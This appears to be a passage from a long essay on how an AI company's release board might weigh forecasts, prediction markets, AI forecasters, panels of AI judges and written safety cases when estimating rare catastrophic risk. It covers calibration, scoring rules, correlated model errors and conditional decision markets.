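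Translating a report's words into probabilities can greatly change its accuracy score. Under the US standard for intelligence writing, "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 80%. If the event happens, a reader who takes it to mean 55% gives the report a Brier score of 0.2025 for that question, and one who takes it to mean 80% gives it 0.04, whichever figure the author meant.

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data. The probabilities that the five analysts read into the reports were strongly correlated with their own forecasts, so they may partly have been reporting what they already believed. Their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate than the market's once they had read the reports and updated them.

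This result gives little support to the claim that market prices are more accurate than written arguments. On Mandel's figures, people who read a report and then write down a probability do about as well as the market. The reports may have done worse mainly because the analysts who wrote them hadn't given probabilities themselves. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), an earlier study by Mandel and Alan Barnes, supports this reading. It scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. This suggests that the board should have the safety team end its forty pages with a probability, which would at least give the team a track record.

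(People often repeat that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%. That figure comes from a comparison with the prices on the same internal market, so it doesn't show that superforecasters beat the analysts' written work.)

### AI forecasters and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to set the final probability.

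ForecastBench reports results on the index that Harford described, which is

100 × (1 − √(Brier score)).

The square root turns the average squared gap back into something like a typical gap, so a score of 70 means a typical gap of 30 percentage points between forecast and outcome. People and AI systems answered different questions, so the organisers first adjust the Brier scores for difficulty. On questions from prediction platforms, they compare each forecast with the market's forecast to make this adjustment.

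"Parity" means that the institute couldn't detect a difference. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results don't prove equality, especially as only 57 of the superforecasters' questions from prediction platforms had resolved by August. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

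The human forecasts date from July 2024, which the institute lists among its caveats. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes them more strongly, noting that the company's superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but both facts are relevant. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

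The more interesting objection is that a forecaster could simply copy the market price. Each question from a prediction platform comes with the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the superforecasters saw that price too. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted it unchanged would score 70.93. The superforecasters scored 75.6 on these questions, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries, 204 of 273, scored no better than copying the price would.

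Dominus also tested 527 entries individually against the market. 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown. This is a little unfair, because the scoring uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more recent and somewhat more accurate.

Without the correction, Cassi's system and the median superforecaster were the only two entries that beat the market. About 90 of the 527 entries could plausibly have been neither better nor worse than the market, and about two of those would appear to beat it by chance alone. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be if they had been picked out afterwards.

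Simple AI forecasters get nearly all their accuracy from the market price. The institute runs baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, the latter barely better than always forecasting 50%. Even the models given the price would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged.

If a board already has a market price, an AI forecaster that mostly repeats it adds little, and the board would be wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It also describes a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In its rationale for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Readers needed the written rationale to learn this,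 because the system's score could not have revealed it, and it affected how they should use the forecast.

The result Good Judgment promotes from that test is less informative. In September 2025 its superforecasters put a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But if the market's 92% was right, anyone who rounded it up to 100% would look better than the market 92 times in 100 and far worse the other eight.

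*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. A combination of its forecasts and the market's prices was more accurate than the prices alone, so its forecasts must have contained information that the prices lacked.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a contest that answers some of these objections. Ten of its professional forecasters give new forecasts every season, and they can see and discuss each other's. The bots can't see them. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score is

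100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. If the humans gave it 80% and the bots 71%, the bots score about −12.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, 2026, gives the most recent results. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

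A p-value that high means the sample can't establish which side was better or rule out a modest difference. With a gap of 0.26, it implies a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. Individual professionals also did better than the team result suggests, since four of them beat every individual bot.

Other contests show the same trend. Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws this: in August, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer tournament, including first. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

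So on questions that resolve within months, the board would lose little accuracy by using a good AI system instead of a human pool. The next section discusses whether either record carries over to questions about AI disasters.

### A model's confidence in its own answer

A forecasting system produces its probability through searches, repeated runs and often a final statistical correction. Getting a single model's confidence in its own answer takes much less work, but that confidence is less dependable, and its reliability varies greatly with how the developers trained the model.

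OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example of a model's confidence becoming less accurate after later training. A common measure of calibration groups a model's answers by confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's gap was 0.7 percentage points after its initial training on text and 7.4 points after the further training that turned it into a helpful assistant.

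In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of text and is scored with a logarithmic penalty. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model gives honest probabilities. Later training often rewards answers that a grader marks as right or that people like, and gives no reward for expressing honest doubt.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests have the same fault. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model should guess even when it has a 5% chance of being right. They propose announcing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

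p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini model answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, according to figures OpenAI published with that paper. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. The usual scoring counts only right answers, so it would rank o4-mini higher despite its much higher error rate.

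Developers can also reward good calibration directly. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q along with each answer. They gave it one point for a right answer and then subtracted the Brier penalty for q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Under this training method, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual confidence in it. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 after this method, with almost no loss of accuracy.

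The choice of scoring rule matters because even a proper rule can favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty instead, a model with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. It would get zero, a better score, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

Calibration also depends heavily on the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions released in early 2025, includes only questions that leading models got wrong. At its release, OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3% of them right but stated such high confidence that its calibration error was around 90%. Even a model that was well calibrated on all the questions people submitted would look overconfident on the ones selected. The result still matters for oversight, because the cases that reach a board are also likely to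 be ones where simple checks have failed.

Overseers can correct a known bias in a model's confidence without retraining the model. If the model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, they can read its 90% as 70%. But they need many answered questions of the same kind to work out the correction, and they have almost none for questions like "Will this release cause serious harm?"

### Five judges who make the same mistake

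If one model is unreliable, an overseer can ask several and take a vote. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94.

If all five make exactly the same mistakes, they always vote together and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Nobody could tell from the judges' individual records which of these two panels was which.

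Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

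Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get better. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. An overseer who uses one AI to check another should therefore worry most about mistakes that both would make.

When judges share some of their errors, the majority is only slightly less accurate, but a unanimous verdict loses much of its value. If five judges all copy a single judgment one time in ten and otherwise decide independently, the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.1. The majority is then right 93% of the time, compared with 94% if the judges always decide independently.

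Suppose the board starts from its 2%, all five judges vote "safe", and each judge is right 80% of the time whether or not the model is harmful. If the judges are independent, a unanimous "safe" is 0.8⁵/0.2⁵, or 1,024, times as likely for a harmless model as for a harmful one. The board needs a factor of only about twenty to reach its threshold. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the factor drops to about 18, which isn't quite enough. With a correlation of 0.5 it is less than 6, and if the judges share all their errors it is 4, the same as for a single judge.

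The factor falls so quickly because five independent judges would all be wrong in only about one in 3,000 cases, and even occasional shared mistakes are far more common than that. Only an unusually diverse panel would keep the correlation between AI judges below 0.1, so a board that treats a unanimous vote as five separate pieces of evidence will probably release models it shouldn't.

Adding more judges helps only up to a point when their errors are correlated. If errors have a correlation of c, the average of any number of equally good estimates is never more accurate than the average of 1/c independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models are at most as accurate as two independent ones. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as that of 925 people on 31 questions. But averaging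 can't remove a bias that most of the models share, and these models leaned towards "yes". Their average forecasts were above 50%, though only about half of the events happened.

Adding more judges can make a pooled forecast less accurate if the extra ones are weak. In the Metaculus contest, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus combines the bots' answers to yes-or-no questions by taking the median, so a large number of poor bots can easily outvote the good ones. In spring 2026 it chose its best ten on questions that the professionals didn't answer, to avoid picking bots that had merely been lucky on the questions that counted.

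A board that wants to use a panel of models could test the panel in a similar way, by giving it old questions with known answers and counting how often the members are wrong together. It would learn most from questions on which a plausible but mistaken argument for safety was available, since that is the kind of mistake the judges are likely to share. (Having the models argue with each other instead of voting is a different method, with its own evidence, which comes up in a later section.)

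## Whether a good record carries over to AI risks and to rare events

The best forecasters earned their records mostly on elections, interest rates and other ordinary events whose outcomes are known within months. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that even on ForecastBench, the questions with known answers leaned towards short-term subjects with plenty of data. The board's question is about AI, and good forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. It is also about a harm so unlikely that the board could never collect enough past cases to check the estimate.

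### The 2022 tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

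According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The Institute reported separately that experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

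Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
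| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% is close to the 2% that the board received from its pool. One such miss doesn't prove much, since about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3% should happen. All four results together look worse, because if the questions were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But the questions weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this affected every row of the table, so the evidence is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

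Superforecasters weren't sceptical of every new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts were even further off, predicting $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

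These results make it harder for the board to follow "the source with the better record". Superforecasters have the better record on geopolitics, experts did better on four questions about AI, and simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as either group overall. Someone has to decide which record is relevant, and they can't do that from the scores alone.

### Four months of argument

In the tournament, the two groups also had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other with written reasons, but neither moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that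 the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

There are also more ordinary explanations. Several participants commented under the institute's announcement that they had argued through slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting their own reasoning by the time it came. Another wanted to set up calls to work out why people disagreed. The tournament is therefore better evidence about arguing in comment threads than about argument in general.

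The institute also could not settle the disagreement by looking at who had been right so far, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate quarter had been much less worried about AI than the rest, the board would have had some reason to prefer low estimates.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people at the extremes of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Those estimates are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, so to reach the concerned group's estimate, a sceptic would need to see something about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe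 as in one that isn't. Few events before 2030 other than a disaster could be that informative.

### Faster than almost everyone expected

The institute now surveys a standing panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. (A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems in the set, so 33% meant solving five of them.)

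In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

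In October 2026 Todd, a member of the panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

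Mathematics produced the biggest misses. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in mid-2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5%. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

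The wording of a question can make a forecast like this look better or worse than it is. The panel's version asked about 2027, 2030 and 2040, and counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, which takes at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 mainly because of this two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His 2% will probably earn an excellent score, since nobody can now meet the rule by the end of 2027, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do would have badly misunderstood it. The mid-2026 forecast of 5% is harder to excuse, because under the two-year rule the chance would have been practically zero.

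Something similar happened with a question closer to oversight. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey, on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

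### Forecasts that did well, and one that ran too fast

Some forecasters did anticipate the progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted AI's best scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, on a scale where 1 is a human expert's level. The forecast was too high for fixing software bugs (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low for cybersecurity exercises (62%, against a result of 82%).

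FrontierMath gives an unusually direct comparison because Todd forecast it too. In August 2025, he predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's predictions. AI passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The 421 had made the better forecast months earlier. They weren't a random sample, since half of them expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the group's long-term views don't explain its success in any simple way.

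They did less well on consequences. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. An outcome with a 30% chance isn't very surprising, but many forecasters had wrongly reasoned that models wouldn't give meaningful help to non-experts. A board needs this kind of estimate, but forecasters had far less data to extrapolate from than they had for test scores.

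*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace it depicted, which they revised to about 75% in July. They had expected AI to fix 85% of a standard set of software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The direction of the error can also depend on what people are forecasting. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications.

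On balance, the board should expect forecasters with good general records to be too slow about AI's abilities. The panel's answers suggest that their risk estimates are therefore too low as well, although more capable AI might also improve safeguards. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Suppose for simplicity that those are the only two possibilities. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance should then put the overall risk at about 0.17%, while someone who thinks it has a 50% chance should put it at 0.54%. If 50% were the right chance, a forecaster who said 10% would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three, even if they judged the danger of each scenario correctly.

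But the board shouldn't dismiss a forecast just because it concerns AI. In an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI that used a particular method of verification. They answered 1% and 2.2%. People who share his concerns had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his views. A board that wants to release a model could easily reject an inconvenient forecast of 2% in the same way.

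### Three thousand harmless releases

Suppose the company points to its own history instead, and says that none of its earlier models did serious harm. If each of n comparable releases had a chance p of serious harm, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that would give a record this clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large,

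because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After ten harmless releases, the exact bound is 26%. To bring it down to the board's threshold of 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 harmless releases, which would take 250 years at one a month. If a single one of them did serious harm, it would need about 4,700 in total.

Even then the releases would have to be comparable, and AI companies release new models because those models can do things the old ones couldn't. A signal's clean record on models that couldn't plan an attack on a power grid is very weak evidence that it will be accurate on a model that can.

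Testing a model thousands of times before release is much easier than releasing thousands of models. If a safety filter blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, the company can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of such requests. But if people make a million dangerous requests after release and any one failure could be disastrous, keeping the total risk below 0.1% requires a failure rate below one in a billion. To show that by testing alone, the company would need about three billion requests without a failure, and all of them would have to be like the ones real attackers will make.

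Forecasters could build up a record on unlikely events in other fields. If a pool gave 0.1% to each of 150 unrelated events and none of them happened, the board could be fairly sure that events the pool puts at 0.1% happen less than 2% of the time. An AI forecaster could answer that many questions quickly. But showing that these events happen no more than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 of them, again with none happening. And if all the events were coups and floods, the board would still have to assume that the pool is as good at judging AI.

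People's estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how they are asked. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds instead of percentages made the estimates about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's experts and superforecasters, who were more used to the subject or to probabilities. Even a far smaller effect could matter to the board, whose decision depends on a factor of twenty. The board should at least ask for some forecasts as percentages and others as "one in how many", then check whether they agree.

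### Calibrated and no help

Calibrated forecasts that don't discriminate between dangerous and harmless cases lead to especially bad decisions when the dangerous cases are rare. Suppose a regulator assesses 100 AI systems, of which five are dangerous, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives every system a 5% chance of being dangerous. The regulator can only treat all 100 alike. If its threshold for blocking a system is below 5%, it blocks the 95 harmless systems along with the dangerous ones, and if the threshold is above 5%, it releases all five dangerous ones.

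Suppose another forecaster gives 50% to ten systems, including all five dangerous ones, and 0% to the other 90. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the regulator can safely release the 90 systems. The Brier scores are 0.0475 for the first forecaster and 0.025 for the second. Someone who gave every system 0% would get 0.05, hardly worse than the first forecaster, despite missing all five dangerous systems. When dangerous cases are rare, overseers should therefore look separately at how a forecaster rated them, because most of the cases in an average score are harmless.

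### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster can even become well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain every day, and an opponent who controls the weather wants to ruin the forecaster's record. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule that the opponent knows, the opponent can send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. But the forecaster can become well calibrated against any such opponent by choosing forecasts partly at random, as long as the opponent has to settle each day's weather before seeing that day's random choice.

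A later, simpler version of the method keeps a tally for each forecast. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and it has rained on 12 more of the "40%" days than it should have and on 6 fewer of the "50%" days. The forecaster now says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. Rain would worsen the "40%" tally if the forecast was 40%, and improve the "50%" tally if it was 50%. A dry day would do the reverse. The "40%" tally is twice as far from zero, so a change to it matters twice as much, but the forecaster is half as likely to change it. The expected effects therefore nearly cancel, whatever the weather. Some pair of neighbouring forecasts will always allow this unless one forecast's tally is already zero, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%. Over a long enough period, the forecasts become calibrated to within about the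 size of the steps, and the forecaster can use smaller steps.

A more demanding test of the same record wouldn't necessarily help. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni considered tests that use a fixed amount of data and that anyone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. He proved that an ignorant forecaster can almost certainly pass them too by randomising in the right way. The proof treats the test as a game against nature. However the data are generated, forecasting the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that a single randomised strategy will almost certainly pass in every case. Later researchers designed tests that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, but nobody can say in advance how much data those tests will need.

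Comparing forecasters works better than testing one alone. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a fixed amount of data is enough to identify which one, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. The forecaster who gave higher probabilities to what actually happened wins. This result supports contests like Metaculus's, which scores bots and professionals this way on the same questions. The test doesn't help if neither forecaster knows much, because one of them will still win.

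There is no reason to think the board's forecasters are randomising to fool anyone, but the theorems show that someone could be this well calibrated without understanding the subject. The board therefore needs to know something about how the forecasters produce their numbers before it can treat calibration as evidence of understanding.

### Questions that nobody will score

Some of the most important forecasts can't be scored. Suppose an organiser promises to pay people in 2100 according to the Brier scores of their forecasts of human extinction. They can collect only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% earns the most. Although the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the payments reward everyone for forecasting 0%, whatever they believe. A prediction market has the same defect, because a contract that pays out after extinction is worthless. The board's question can also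 go unanswered, because if the directors withhold the model, nobody finds out what it would have done.

One substitute is to reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The 2022 tournament's organisers paid bonuses partly on this basis, because skill at these predictions might be an early sign of who is reliable about the distant future. If everyone expects the others to be honest and well informed, each person's best guess at the median is often their own honest estimate. But if everyone expects the others to say 1%, everyone does best by saying 1%, whatever the truth is. The method measures how well people know the group's opinion, and that opinion is evidence about the risk only if the group is well informed.

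In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' estimates gave lower estimates of the risk of every kind of catastrophe. People with good judgment may see less danger, but the way the tournament measured judgment could also explain the result. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, so they would have scored badly on this measure even if they were right about AI.

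Another substitute is to score people on smaller or earlier events. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They put the chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031 at one in four. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Answers to these questions will show who understood the path towards a catastrophe, though someone could predict every earlier step correctly and still be wrong about the catastrophe itself.

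Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions about AI. Later results mostly support this, since it is not yet possible to tell from forecasters' general skill or early success whose long-term estimates to believe.

### Arguments about cases without precedent

An argument has a clear advantage over a record here because it can apply to something that has never happened before. Engineers can show that a bridge of a new design will stand because they know how steel behaves and have tested the parts. The forty-page safety case could work the same way if serious harm requires several things to go wrong at once.

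Suppose an attacker can do serious harm only by getting past two safeguards, and each safeguard stops all of about 100 realistic attacks in testing. By the rule of three, each fails at most about 3% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at most about 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03). Establishing that limit by testing the two safeguards together would take roughly 3,000 tests instead of 200.

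The low risk estimate depends on the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. If the same trick defeats both in 1% of attacks, the risk is at least 1%, ten times the threshold, and testing each safeguard separately would probably not reveal the shared weakness. A legible argument shows the assumption, so an outside evaluator could challenge it by looking for a trick that works on both. If a pool made the same assumption in reaching a low estimate, the board would receive the estimate without seeing the assumption behind it.

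An argument can also identify the right mechanism but misjudge the size of its effect. In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of AI progress would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He also correctly identified AI agents as the next stage. But his numerical forecasts were too low, partly because he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last. A board that had checked his reasoning would have found it sound and still been unprepared for the models that arrived a year later.

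An argument also has no accuracy score, so nobody can say that this team's forty-page safety cases are right 95% of the time. But the team can attach probabilities to claims within the argument that will soon be tested, such as the claim that hired attackers won't get past both safeguards within a month. After a few releases, the board would know whether the team's probabilities for such claims were reliable. The attackers might also find a trick that defeats both safeguards. If they didn't, the board would still have to judge how likely someone with more time or skill was to find one.

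## Whether a signal stays accurate once decisions depend on it

Most of the records described so far come from forecasts that, like a forecast of rain, had little or no effect on the outcome. But a board that acts on a risk estimate changes the risk, and anyone who cares about its decision has a reason to influence the estimate. A good record on elections or interest rates can't show whether a signal would stay accurate under those conditions.

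### Letting prices choose

Hanson's *Futarchy* sets out an ambitious plan for acting on bare signals. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law whenever a betting market clearly estimated that it would raise that measure. The estimate comes from comparing two sets of bets on future welfare, one that counts only if the proposal passes and one that counts only if it fails. The organiser cancels the set that doesn't count and returns the money.

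The blogger Dynomight gives a smaller example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Tesla's chair could open two markets on the company's share price. Bets in the first count only if she fires Elon Musk, and bets in the second count only if he stays. If the price is higher in the first market, perhaps she should fire him. People call this arrangement a decision market.

In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets ran conditional markets, which took bets on each party's share of the presidential vote if a given candidate became the Republican nominee. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) used those prices to show how such markets could inform a decision.

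The board could use a contract that pays one dollar if a release leads to serious harm, with a refund if the board withholds the model. A price of 2 cents would then mean a 2% chance of harm given release. This conditional forecast can differ greatly from the risk that releasing the model would create.

### Harm given release

Suppose a new model is safe with probability 90% and dangerous with probability 10%. If the board releases it, a safe model has a 1% chance of doing serious harm and a dangerous one has a 50% chance. The risk of releasing it regardless is

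0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%.

Now suppose traders expect the board to run tests first, and the tests stop 80% of dangerous models and no safe ones. The board then releases a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The chance of harm given release is

(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5)/0.92 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

So 2.1 cents is the correct price, and nobody could expect to profit by moving it. Suppose also that this harm would be only about 32 times the benefit of release, which puts the board's threshold at 3% instead of 0.1%. The directors see 2.1%, conclude that the model is safe enough, and skip the tests to save a month. The risk is then 5.9%, because the price was low only on the assumption that they would test.

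They wouldn't see the problem in the market's record. If the company had tested every earlier model, about 2.1% of its releases would have done harm, as the prices implied. The low death rate of the pneumonia patients with asthma was misleading in the same way.

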